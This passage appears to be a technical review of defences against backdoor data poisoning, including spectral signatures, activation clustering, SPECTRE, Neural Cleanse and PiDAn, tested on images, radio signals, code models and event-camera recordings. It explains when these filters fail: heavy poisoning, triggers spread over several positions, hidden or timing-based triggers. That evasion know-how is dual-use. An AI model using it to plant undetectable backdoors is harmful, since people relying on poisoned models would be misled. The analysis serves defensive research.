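| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 0.85 | 0.811 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.545 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 0.94 | 0.940 | 1.00 |
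| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 0.90 | 0.894 | 0.99 |

On the X-rays, the spectral score was almost perfect at every poisoning rate, and the apparent decline comes from the counting method. One run at 5% poisoning confirms this. The target class held 1,449 X-rays, and all 145 in the highest-scoring tenth were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the score was still good when a third of the class was poisoned, but it collapsed when half was, and the counting method does not explain that collapse.

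### Why half of a class is too much

Tamang calls the spectral failure unexplained. Simple arithmetic suggests a cause, though it is a conjecture that Tamang's experiments did not test.

Suppose that the trigger shifts every poisoned image by the same distance D along the scored direction, and that the clean images do not vary. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, the class mean lies εD from the clean images and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned ones. The score squares these distances, so a poisoned image's score exceeds a clean image's score by a factor of

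((1 − ε)/ε)²

On CIFAR-10 the factor is 100 with 500 poisoned images, 4 with 2,500 and 1 with 5,000. At 5,000 the mean lies halfway between the poisoned and clean groups, and squaring the distances removes the information about which side an image is on. On the X-rays the factor never falls below 6.6, because 10% of that dataset is only 471 images, against 1,214 clean ones in the target class.

This is masking again, but here it happens because the poisoned images shift the mean. The direction should be easy to find, since the shift adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)D², which is largest when ε is one half. If this explanation is right, a plot of the projections before squaring would show two separate clusters. Centring on the median instead of the mean would help when a third of the class is poisoned, but not when half of it is. If more than half were poisoned, the factor would drop below 1 and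 the filter would tend to remove clean images.

The calculation leaves out three things, any of which could explain why the within-class AUROC is 0.58 rather than the predicted 0.5. It ignores variation among clean images and among poisoned ones, which determines how many change places in the ranking when the factor is as low as 4. The direction of greatest variation may also differ from the direction of the shift. And D may change with the poisoning rate, because a network trained with 5,000 patched images can learn different features from one trained with 500.

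The 1.5ε rule fails at this rate regardless of the ranking. With an accurate estimate of 5,000 poisoned images, it would delete 7,500 images from each class, but the nine other classes have only about 4,400 each.

### Activation clustering and its size limit

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) cluster the same features instead of ranking the images. They compress each class's features from the network's last hidden layer to ten dimensions, then split the class into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle. They reason that the network recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by its own features, but classifies a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the features of a stop sign plus the trigger.

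The clustering experiments all used triggers in fixed positions: inverted pixels in the bottom-right corner of handwritten digits, a yellow note near the bottom centre of stop signs, and a signature at the end of film reviews. On the digits, with 10% poisoning, clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. It made no mistakes on the signs or the reviews.

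K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender must test whether either group is poison. The most reliable test that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found was to retrain the network without the suspect group and then classify that group. The retrained network mostly classifies poisoned stop signs as stop signs, while it still classifies genuine speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs. Another test needs less computation because it uses only the sizes of the groups. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and poisoned ones split according to the amount of poison, so a small group is suspicious.

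Tamang used the size test and flagged the smaller group only if it held at most 35% of its class. At 10% poisoning, half of CIFAR-10's target class is poisoned. If k-means separates the poisoned and clean images correctly, each group holds half the class, and the filter flags nothing. Tamang confirmed that the filter flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs but did not inspect the groups, so k-means may have separated the images correctly.

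The filter switches off once the attacker adds more than a certain number of images. Assuming correct groups, this limit is 2,692 images on CIFAR-10, or 5.4% of the dataset, and about 650 images on the X-rays, or 14% of the dataset. The CIFAR-10 experiment at 5% was just under the limit. An attacker who knows the rule can disable the filter by adding more poison.

Raising the limit would produce more false alarms. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found clean classes that split 70/30, and a 35% limit would flag the smaller part of each. Tamang's false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 data probably arose the same way, since the images flagged in the two affected runs would make up 34.6% and 30.0% of a single class. The retraining test has no size limit, but Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did not try it on a class that was half poison.

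Tamang also combined the two filters by averaging each image's spectral rank with its clustering flag, which counts as 1 or 0. This raised the AUROC on the X-rays to at least 0.996 at every rate. The spectral ranking within the target class was already almost perfect there, so the flag probably helped mainly by identifying the class. On CIFAR-10, the combined score reached 0.968 and 0.963 at the two lower rates. At 10% it stayed at 0.545 because every flag was 0.

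### SPECTRE and pixels in several places

The spectral score can also fail when little of the training data is poisoned. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that triggers often shift the features along a direction in which clean images hardly vary, and the filter then scores images along the wrong direction.

Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and the trigger shifts 5% of the class by 6 along B. The variance is then 100 along A and 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 2.7, along B. The spectral score therefore measures position along A, where the poisoned images look ordinary, even though the trigger shifts them by six standard deviations along B.

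SPECTRE first rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, dividing A by 10 and B by 1 leaves variances of 1 and 2.7, so B becomes the direction of greatest variation. The divisors must reflect the spread of the clean images only. A defender who computed them from the whole class would divide B by √2.7, leaving a variance of 1 in both directions, and the extra spread caused by the poison would again hide it.

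SPECTRE estimates the clean mean and covariance (the variances of the features and how they vary together) robustly. It checks for more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, discards the samples responsible and estimates again, repeating until it finds no such excess. This requires far more samples than features, but Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 features and only about 5,000 images per class. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the features to the k directions in which they vary most. No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 100, SPECTRE removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case. Choosing the k that left the most conspicuous outliers after whitening raised the average to 98% and the worst case to 87%.

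SPECTRE's final score is a compromise between two simpler ones. Projecting onto a single direction misses poison that is spread over several, while measuring the total length over all k directions can let noise hide a weak signal. SPECTRE uses every direction but gives more weight to those that still vary most after whitening. In a test with 500 poisoned images carrying a one-pixel trigger, projecting onto the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while the weighted score left none.

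The robust covariance estimate also matters. In a test with 250 such images, SPECTRE removed 131 without whitening, 203 when whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate, and 249 with the robust one.

In another experiment, Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned images into one, two or three groups, each with a single-pixel trigger in a different position. At test time, the attacker sets all the trigger pixels at once. The table shows how many poisoned images each filter removed when it could delete 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had added. Hayase and colleagues gave the clustering filter the correct answer about which cluster held more poison.

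| Poisoned images | Trigger positions | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 500 | 2 | 172 | 186 | 495 |
| 500 | 3 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| 250 | 1 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 250 | 2 | 9 | 35 | 237 |
| 250 | 3 | 0 | 35 | 241 |

Spreading the trigger over several positions greatly helped the attacker against the spectral score. With 500 images and three positions, the attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 97% after spectral filtering. The spectral score relies on the poisoned images shifting in the same direction. Three groups can shift in three different directions, in which case each adds only about a third of the variance. Spreading the trigger had the opposite effect on the z-scores for single pixels on a black border.

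The groups' pixels differ in colour as well as position, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. Hayase and colleagues also randomly shifted and flipped the images during training, which they note may make the network sensitive to the trigger colour in several places. A network trained without these shifts, like Tamang's, might treat two positions as even more different.

SPECTRE's advantage also depends on the classes. The results in the table are for trucks labelled as deer. Hayase and colleagues repeated the test with nine other pairs of classes, using 125 poisoned images and three positions. SPECTRE removed at least 108 of the poisoned images for four pairs, but at most one for three others. For one of those three, dogs labelled as cats, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time afterwards.

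A filter that misses the poison can help the attacker. When 125 images carried a one-pixel trigger, the spectral filter removed about 188 clean images and no poisoned ones, and attack success rose from 63% to 83%. Part of that rise may be chance, since there was only one training run per setting, but removing clean images does raise the poisoned share of the class. SPECTRE uses the same 1.5ε rule, which removes many clean images when the attack consists of flipped labels. It is also unlikely to work when half of a class is poisoned, because robust estimation requires most of the images to be clean.

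The number of directions matters outside images too. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the spectral score on models that summarise computer code. At 1% poisoning, attack success after filtering averaged 10.8% when the score used ten or more directions and 97.8% when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10% poisoning, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

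The usual setting for code, with ten directions and the 1.5ε rule, stopped all three types of trigger at 1% poisoning. At 5% and 10%, two of the three still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The number of poisoned samples left after filtering is a more likely reason than equal distances from the mean, since the scores of poisoned and clean samples would still differ by a factor of 81 if 10% of the scored samples were poisoned. Without a defence, 1% poisoning was enough for 100% attack success, so at 10% a filter that catches nine-tenths of the poison may achieve nothing. Consistent with this, Le and colleagues found that recall predicted attack success after retraining poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31, while the share of the remaining data that is clean predicted it better, at 0.76.

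### Poison that does not contain the trigger

All these attacks put the trigger into the training images, but *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that does not. The attacker starts with a correctly labelled image of the target class, say a dog. An algorithm then changes each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale to bring the image's features as close as possible to those of an image from another class with the trigger pasted on. The result looks like an ordinary dog, but its features in the network resemble those of the other image. The algorithm pastes the trigger in random places during the search, so the attacker can later put it anywhere.

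Saha and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection. They retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell the two classes in each pair apart. The target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. Accuracy on test images with the trigger in random places fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images was still 98.2%.

They then gave the spectral filter the correct target class and let it delete 135 of the 900 images. It removed no poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

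Saha and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between poisoned and clean features, but overlap alone would not produce zeros. A filter that deleted 135 images at random would remove about 15 poisoned ones, and the chance of missing all 100 is less than one in ten million. The poisoned images must have been closer to the class mean than typical clean images, at least along the scored direction, possibly because the algorithm pulled them all towards similar features and so made them vary less than genuine photographs.

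Saha and colleagues' training method also removed the effect that the spectral score relies on. They froze every layer before the last, so the poison could not change the features, and training could not amplify the trigger. Retraining more layers would allow this amplification, but it also weakens the attack. In a variant based on an earlier layer's features, accuracy on triggered images was 50% when only the last layer was retrained and 65% when the last three were. Saha and colleagues did not run the spectral filter on those networks.

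## Radio signals and traffic signs: MAD rules and a patch moved to five positions

A defender can compute a MAD over the samples in one class to find unusual samples, or over a model's classes to find an unusual class. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used the MAD to compare clean and poisoned radio signals. Neural Cleanse, the method they adapted, uses it to compare classes.

### A trigger with no position

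The radio network classifies signals by modulation type, the way a signal encodes data. Each signal consists of 128 points in a plane. A point's distance from the origin is the signal's amplitude at that moment, and its angle is the phase. The attacker rotates all 128 points by the same small angle and changes the signal's modulation label, from QAM16 to 8PSK in the main experiment.

The rotation applies to the whole signal, so this trigger has no placement, and it leaves every amplitude unchanged. If the phases of the clean signals are random, the average signal is close to zero, and a rotated signal is about as far from it as the original was. A filter based on distance from the average, like the one Chen and colleagues tried on faces, would therefore not detect the rotation. The network learned the rotation easily, and 100 poisoned signals were enough for more than 90% attack success at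 every noise level.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu first tried to weaken the trigger by rotating the training signals at random. At one noise level, accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when they rotated the incoming signals as well. Accuracy fell because random rotation scrambles the phase, which carries much of the information that distinguishes modulation types.

### Why 480 poisoned signals stood out and 48 did not

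For the outlier test, they computed an anomaly index from the activations of the network's last hidden layer, with a cut-off of 2. They poisoned either 48 or 480 signals per label, which is 6% or 60% of the 800 training signals of each type at one noise level. The clean and poisoned signals differed clearly with 480 poisoned signals per label, but the difference was not statistically significant with 48.

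The MAD rule alone would tend to produce the opposite result. Suppose the target class has 800 clean signals with normally distributed scores, and every poisoned signal lies six standard deviations above their mean. With 48 poisoned signals, each would have a scaled index of about 5.5. With 480, the poisoned signals would make up 37.5% of the class, shifting the median and increasing the MAD enough to lower the index to about 2.0.

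So something other than the rule must explain the result. Attack success also rose with the number of poisoned signals, so the network probably learned the rotation better from 480 examples, which moved the activations of rotated signals further from the clean ones. Sample size also matters, because an average over 480 signals has about a third of the standard error of an average over 48. A difference of the same size can therefore be significant with 480 signals but not with 48.

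This kind of comparison needs one group known to be clean and another known to be poisoned, which a defender doesn't have. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report no true or false positive rate at the cut-off of 2 and do not explain how the layer's 64 activations become one score. In part of their description, the method flags labels instead of signals, but that cannot work with only two modulation types. Because the median of two numbers is halfway between them, both lie one MAD away from it and have an unscaled index of 1, however different they are.

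As an alternative, they reduced the activations to two or three dimensions and separated the clean and poisoned signals there. With 80 poisoned signals, this was more than 98% accurate, and they conclude that clustering works even when few samples are poisoned. But they drew the boundary with a support vector machine, which learns from examples already labeled as clean or poisoned. They also tested the MAD with 48 signals and clustering with 80, so the results do not show which is more sensitive.

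### One number per class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) starts from a trained model and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. Its reasoning is that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Making a model classify any picture as a "cat" normally takes large changes to the picture, but if the model has a backdoor targeting "cat", a small patch is enough.

For each class, an algorithm searches for the smallest trigger that sends nearly all clean images to that class. It adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

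new image = (1 − m) × image + m × Δ

The search minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the sum of the mask's values. That sum is the trigger's size, the only number the outlier test uses. A class is suspicious if its trigger size is more than 2 scaled MADs below the median.

In a traffic-sign model whose trigger sizes have a median of 64.5 and a scaled MAD of 13.2, a class with a trigger of size 16.1 has an index of (64.5 − 16.1) / 13.2, or about 3.7. Because size cannot be negative, no class in this model could have an index above 4.9, however strong its backdoor.

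Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They had trained four of these themselves, poisoning 10% to 20% of the data with a white square in the bottom-right corner. The index was above 3 for all six models and below 2 for the clean versions of the same models.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's claim that an index above 2 means a more than 95% probability of being an outlier comes from this paper, but one of the paper's own experiments contradicts it. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the rule flagged the infected class and 23 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged classes were infected. That many false alarms is unsurprising if the sizes are normally distributed, since about 29 clean classes would then fall below the cut-off by chance. But the rule flagged no classes in the clean version of the same model, so the normal distribution doesn't reliably predict the number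 of false alarms either.

Raising the threshold to allow for the number of classes would have left the infected class undetected. Xiang and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 3.94 for 1,282 clean classes, and the infected class had an index of 3.91.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also assume that most classes are clean. An attacker who plants backdoors for more than half of the classes would make small triggers the norm.

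The index does not identify individual poisoned samples, but the reconstructed trigger may help to find them. In the four models with a white square, it appeared in the same corner as the original, though sometimes much smaller. Wang, Yao and colleagues use the reconstructed trigger to find the neurons that respond to the backdoor, then block incoming images that activate them. A defender with the training data could check those images the same way. This would be less certain for the other two models, whose reconstructed triggers differed from the originals in position and appearance.

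### How PiDAn weights the samples

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, also compute one number per class, but they derive it from the training samples, so the method can go on to pick out individual ones. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Record every image's features in the last layer, centre them using a few clean test images, and scale each feature vector to length 1.
2. Find the directions that account for 95% of the variation in the class, and remove them from every vector.
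3. Give each image a weight so that the weighted sum of the remaining vectors is as long as possible, while the squares of the weights add up to 1.
4. Check whether the weights look like one normal distribution or a mixture of two.

Most images in the class are genuine, so the directions removed in step 2 should mainly describe genuine images. Removing them should leave little of a genuine image and more of a poisoned one. The poisoned images' remainders should also point the same way, so they reinforce each other in the sum and get large weights.

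Each weight is proportional to the projection of an image's remainder onto the direction in which the remainders are strongest. PiDAn is therefore close to the spectral score, except that it first deletes the directions that dominate the class. SPECTRE rescales those directions for the same reason. But if the trigger is strong and much of the class is poisoned, the shift it causes may be one of those directions, and step 2 would delete it.

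Step 4 uses a likelihood ratio:

J = −2 log(likelihood under one normal distribution / likelihood under a mixture of two)

A large J means that two groups fit the weights much better than one. J alone cannot serve as a test, because the weights in clean classes are not exactly normal either. If a single normal distribution were correct, J would rarely exceed about 8, but in models with only two classes it was between 26 and 119 for the clean class and between 360 and 1,104 for the infected class.

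Wang, Li and colleagues therefore compare the classes with each other. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its J from the median J, divided by 1.1926 times the "absolute pairwise difference". This difference is a robust measure of spread like the MAD, but it uses the distances between the classes' J values instead of their distances from the median. Only classes with a J above the median can be flagged.

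### Cut-offs of 2, 2.5 and 3

The tests of the index used 20 classes of ImageNet photographs and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The three attacks were the patch attack from *BadNets*, the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, and TaCT, which also adds triggered images with correct labels so that the trigger alone does not determine the class. The ranges in the table cover all three attacks. The second column gives the share of clean classes that would exceed the cut-off if their values were normally distributed.

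| Cut-off | Expected false alarms | Clean classes flagged, ImageNet | Clean classes flagged, traffic signs | Infected classes flagged, ImageNet | Infected classes flagged, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 12.1–13.2% | 9.8–11.0% | 92–100% | 96.7–100% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 8.4–9.5% | 7.4–7.9% | 92–100% | 96.7–100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6–2.1% | 4.0–5.5% | 88–100% | 96.7–100% |

Wang, Li and colleagues describe a cut-off of 3 as a confidence level of 99.9%, but false alarms were at least ten times more frequent than that implies. On the traffic signs, a cut-off of 3 flags about two of the 42 clean classes along with the infected one, so only about one in three flagged classes is infected. With a cut-off of 2, about one in five is. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 removed at least half of the false alarms on both datasets and lost few detections, so 3 was the better choice here.

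After flagging a class, the defender splits its weights into two groups with k-means and treats the smaller group as poison. On the traffic signs, this caught 97.5% to 98.5% of the poisoned images but also flagged about 12% to 13% of the genuine ones. Like the size test in activation clustering, this step assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned.

### The patch in five positions

The main traffic-sign experiments used an 8×8 patch in the bottom-right corner of 32×32 images. Wang, Li and colleagues then placed the patch in each corner and in the middle, and separately varied its size. These were the anomaly indices of the infected class:

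| Position | Anomaly index | Patch size | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 17.94 | 3×3 | 12.96 |
| Top right | 14.06 | 4×4 | 14.58 |
| Bottom left | 14.26 | 5×5 | 10.04 |
| Bottom right | 10.43 | 6×6 | 11.46 |
| Middle | 13.08 | 7×7 | 12.67 |

Every value is more than three times the cut-off of 3. For this dataset and network, the result supports the claim that PiDAn can flag the infected class wherever the attacker puts the patch.

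The five-position test is much weaker evidence that some positions are easier to detect than others. Wang, Li and colleagues do not state which of the three attacks they used for it, how many models they trained for each position, or how much the index varied between training runs. Their results for different patch sizes give a rough idea of that variation. The index rises from 3×3 to 4×4, drops at 5×5 and rises again, which looks more like chance than an effect of size. Its standard deviation is 1.7 across the five sizes and 2.7 across the five positions. With only five values in each group, chance could easily produce that difference.

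Another of their traffic-sign experiments also gives reason for caution. When they varied the share of variation removed in step 2 from 95% to 99%, the index stayed between 34.5 and 37.5, about two and a half times the average across the five positions. Some unstated difference in the set-up must have changed the index far more than moving the patch did.

The index also does not measure how many poisoned images the filter catches. J adds up evidence over all images in the class, so it can be very large even if the two groups of weights overlap and k-means puts many images in the wrong group. Wang, Li and colleagues report no true or false positive rates for the individual positions.

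The amount of poison had a clearer effect. With 5% poisoning, the index fell to about 2 on both datasets, so a cut-off of 3 would miss the infected class. At 10% and above, it stayed above 3 for every attack. The percentage is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of genuine ones. It must refer to the target class, because the 800 poisoned images in the main traffic-sign experiments are only 2.3% of the 35,288 genuine images in the whole dataset, yet the index was well above 3 in those experiments. On ImageNet, 5% therefore means about 40 poisoned images alongside 800 genuine ones.

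At that rate, the attack still succeeded about 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on the traffic signs. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that backdoors are considered dangerous because they typically succeed more than 95% of the time. But an attacker who can try repeatedly, or who needs only one misread sign, may accept 80% to avoid detection.

### Attack success at a fixed position

Position can matter more for whether the backdoor works. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared the same five positions on three datasets, with four networks and five training runs per setting. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of each dataset and used pretrained networks with most layers frozen. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, small patches worked worse in the middle than in the corners, but patches with sides 8% as long as the image's worked about equally well in all five positions. On TinyImageNet,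 a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the attack mostly failed unless the patch was in the middle.

They conclude that no position is best for every dataset. The effect of position also depends on the patch's colour, which supports this conclusion. A black patch in the corner of a handwritten digit image had little success because the corners are already black, while a white patch there worked well. In the raw-pixel calculations above, a white patch also had its highest z-scores on a black border.

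### Moving the patch after training

The attacker can also place the trigger differently in training and in use. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 models with a 3×3 patch in the bottom-right corner of a quarter of the training images. Moving the patch two or three pixels in the test images reduced attack success from 100% to below 50%, and flipping the test images horizontally reduced it to about 1%.

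These models were so sensitive because the patch never moved during training. Li and colleagues applied the usual random shifts before they added the patch. When they randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images after adding the patch, the attack succeeded 100% of the time even on flipped test images. It also worked on printed pictures photographed from different distances, where the ordinary attack failed.

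Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, found the same sensitivity with far less poison. They put an 8×8 patch on 100 CIFAR-10 images and trained each model ten times. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time only when the patch was in the same place in training and testing. They suspected that a layer averaging features over all positions would remove this dependence. It did in a large speech-recognition network, where a short tone worked at the beginning, middle or end of a recording regardless of its place in training. In the image network, it raised success at other positions to at most 33%.

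Only the trigger's placement in the training data can affect a filter on that data. Moving the patch by three pixels at test time can defeat the attack, but it leaves every training outlier score unchanged. An attacker who wants a backdoor that works anywhere has to vary the trigger's placement in training, which changes the data being filtered.

Varying the trigger's placement during training does not necessarily weaken the attack. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues put a small black patch on 40% of the chest X-rays in a training set, either always in the centre or at a random place in each image. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the target disease with at least 90% confidence in a patient who did not have it. They trained four models per setting, and the best average success rate during training was 99.8% for the fixed patch and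 99.1% for the random one.

The worst average rate during training was lower for the fixed patch (67%) than for the random one (90%), although the fixed-patch models varied widely. Nwadike and colleagues did not test whether an outlier score could detect either kind of poisoned X-ray.

### Detecting patches in random places

PiDAn's ImageNet experiments come closer to such a test. They used a 30×30 patch in varying positions, apparently from image to image, and added 400 poisoned images to 800 genuine ones in the target class. For the patch attack, the index flagged every infected class at a cut-off of 3. The k-means step then caught 96.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the genuine ones. Detection is still possible, then, when the patch moves and a third of the class is poisoned. Wang, Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a fixed patch, so it is less clear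 whether moving the patch makes detection harder.

They also ran the spectral filter on ImageNet and report that it removed less than half of the poisoned images. Their settings let the filter delete only 15% of the class, or 180 images, so it could remove at most 45% of the 400 poisoned ones. The number of poisoned images it removed ranged from 0 to 174 across the ten pairs of source and target classes. They do not state which attack they used, and in the hidden-trigger attack the training images contain no patch.

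Varying the trigger's position may also make a backdoor harder for Neural Cleanse to detect. Koffas and colleagues report that an earlier attack by Salem and colleagues bypassed it with triggers that worked in any position, but that attack poisoned about 30% of the data. Those triggers also varied in pattern, so position may not be the reason. If a patch activates the backdoor anywhere, the search for a small mask should succeed at any of those places, so varying the position alone should make the search easier.

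The network's architecture can change the result even when the trigger's position stays the same. Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with a green patch in the centre. It identified the target class in two of the four architectures, flagged the wrong class in a third and found nothing in the fourth. PiDAn was tested at all five positions on a single traffic-sign architecture, so those results don't show how detection varies with architecture.

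### Objects on the face

A trigger can also be a physical object in front of the camera. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, white tape, coloured dot stickers, two temporary tattoos and clip-on earrings. They then retrained the last two layers of a pretrained face-recognition network on a training set in which 25% of the photographs were poisoned. In one architecture, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time with every object except the earrings, for which the rate was 69%. In two other architectures, the rates for the earrings were 58% and 85%.

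Wenger and colleagues attribute the earrings' weakness to their position. Face-recognition networks respond strongly to the centre of the face and weakly to its edge, so they struggle to learn a trigger there. Using earrings as the trigger also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to between 63% and 92%, which is another drawback for the attacker. An attacker who uses physical objects therefore has less freedom of placement than one who edits pixels.

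They also tested four defences, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and Neural Cleanse, and found all of them ineffective. Their main explanation is that these defences rely on poisoned and clean images producing different activations inside the network, and physical triggers do not create that difference. This is plausible, because sunglasses are common in photographs. Freezing most of the network may also contribute, as in Saha and colleagues' experiments.

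The amount of poison could also explain the results of the two filters that inspect training data. The training set had about 428 clean photographs, or roughly 43 per person. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the attacker adds about 143 photographs to the target person's class, so about 77% of that class is poisoned. Even at 15%, the lowest rate that Wenger and colleagues give for a highly effective attack, about 64% of the class is poisoned. Methods that treat the majority of a class as genuine would fail at these rates even if the trigger were a white square. If Wenger and colleagues ran the filters at such rates, the results do not show whether physical objects are harder to detect than digital patches.

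Later work tries to identify the trigger object from the finished model instead. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, search for natural triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method ranked the correct object among its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. A defender who knows the object could then look for it in the training photographs, wherever on the face it appears.

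## Event-camera recordings: triggers placed in time

An ordinary video camera takes complete pictures at a fixed rate. Each pixel of an event camera works independently and reports an event only when its brightness changes. An event consists of the pixel's position, the time, and a polarity that indicates whether the pixel became brighter or darker. Since a recording is a list of these events, an attacker can hide a trigger in their timing without changing any positions.

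Spiking neural networks are a common choice for such data. The developer first divides the recording into time bins and counts the events at each pixel in each bin. The network's neurons send each other brief pulses, called spikes, instead of continuous numbers. Each neuron adds its inputs to a running total, the membrane potential, which leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the potential resets to zero. Because of the leak, the timing of the inputs matters. If the threshold is 1 and half of the potential leaks away between bins, two inputs of 0.6 in the same bin add up to 1.2 and make the neuron fire. In neighbouring bins they reach only 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the neuron does not fire.

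### The same events at different times

In their July 2026 paper *Temporal Poisoning*, Roberto Riaño and colleagues exploit this sensitivity in a clean-label attack. They divide each recording into 16 bins of equal duration and test three triggers. The burst trigger compresses the whole recording into a single bin. The front-loading trigger moves all events into the first four bins. The shift trigger delays every event by eight bins, half the recording, and events pushed past the end reappear at the beginning.

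None of these triggers adds, removes or relocates an event. If X_b is the table of counts in bin b, adding up the bins gives

Σ_b X_b(x, y, polarity) = number of events at pixel (x, y) with that polarity

The right-hand side contains no times, so the attack does not change the sum or any score computed from it. If the attacker picks the recordings to poison at random from the target class, such a score has an expected AUROC of 0.5 within that class. The labels are also correct, so there is no mismatch between content and label to detect.

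Riaño and colleagues confirmed this with STRIP, a defence that blends a sample with clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction stays stable. When they summed the recordings over time before blending, STRIP caught 1% of the poisoned samples at a 1% false positive rate, no better than chance, for every trigger, dataset and network. Blending bin by bin kept the timing, but STRIP still caught at most 2% in all but one case, where it caught 8%.

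### Where the burst sits

The experiments used three datasets. N-MNIST contains handwritten digits filmed by a moving event camera, DVS-Gesture contains 11 types of hand and arm gestures, and CIFAR10-DVS contains CIFAR-10 pictures filmed as they move on a monitor. The attacker altered 10% of the target class in N-MNIST (592 recordings) and CIFAR10-DVS (90 recordings). DVS-Gesture has only 97 recordings in the target class, and the attacker altered 48 of them. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three training runs, for a convolutional network and a transformer.

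| Dataset | Network | Burst | Front-loading | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Convolutional | 100% | 69% | 22% |
| N-MNIST | Transformer | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| DVS-Gesture | Convolutional | 84% | 73% | 2% |
| DVS-Gesture | Transformer | 100% | 53% | 3% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Convolutional | 78% | 100% | 5% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Transformer | 63% | 100% | 4% |

The attack sometimes lowers accuracy on clean recordings so much that a defender could notice it without any filter. The poisoned DVS-Gesture transformers classified only 67% to 70% of clean recordings correctly, compared with 93% for a clean model.

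Riaño and colleagues then varied when the burst appeared in the recording. On DVS-Gesture, with the convolutional network, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the burst in the first bin and 80% in the last, but only 18% in the ninth. CIFAR10-DVS showed the same pattern, while on N-MNIST the attack stayed strong at every position. The table above uses the first bin for DVS-Gesture and the ninth for the other two datasets, so its CIFAR10-DVS figures for the burst come from a position where the attack is weak.

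They do not explain why the middle is worse, and an explanation proposed for a similar result in speech can't apply to DVS-Gesture. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) added an inaudible 21 kHz tone to the beginning, middle or end of one-second recordings of spoken words. With tones of 20 to 80 milliseconds, the middle was the worst position for a small convolutional network, and the end was the best for a recurrent one. With tones of a quarter of a second or more, position made no difference to the convolutional networks. Koffas and colleagues suggest that a short tone works better where it does not overlap with speech, which tends to be in the middle. On DVS-Gesture, the burst moves the whole recording into one bin, which leaves nothing to interfere with the burst.

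Riaño and colleagues attribute the shift's failure to two factors: it keeps the intervals between events, except at the ends, and the network averages its output over all bins. But Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, found that a delay of one to five bins out of ten gave nearly 100% success on three datasets. They took recordings from other classes and changed their labels, so the delay was the only reliable clue to the target label. In a clean-label attack, the recordings already contain features of the target class, so the network can learn to predict that class while relying less on the delay. The two experiments also differ in their networks and in how they handle the ends of a recording when delaying it, so the labels may not fully explain the different results.

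### Filters that use the network's features

Spectral signatures and activation clustering use features from the trained network. Riaño and colleagues averaged those features over time, as the network does before its final decision. The averaged features can still carry information about a trigger's timing, because timing affects which neurons fire.

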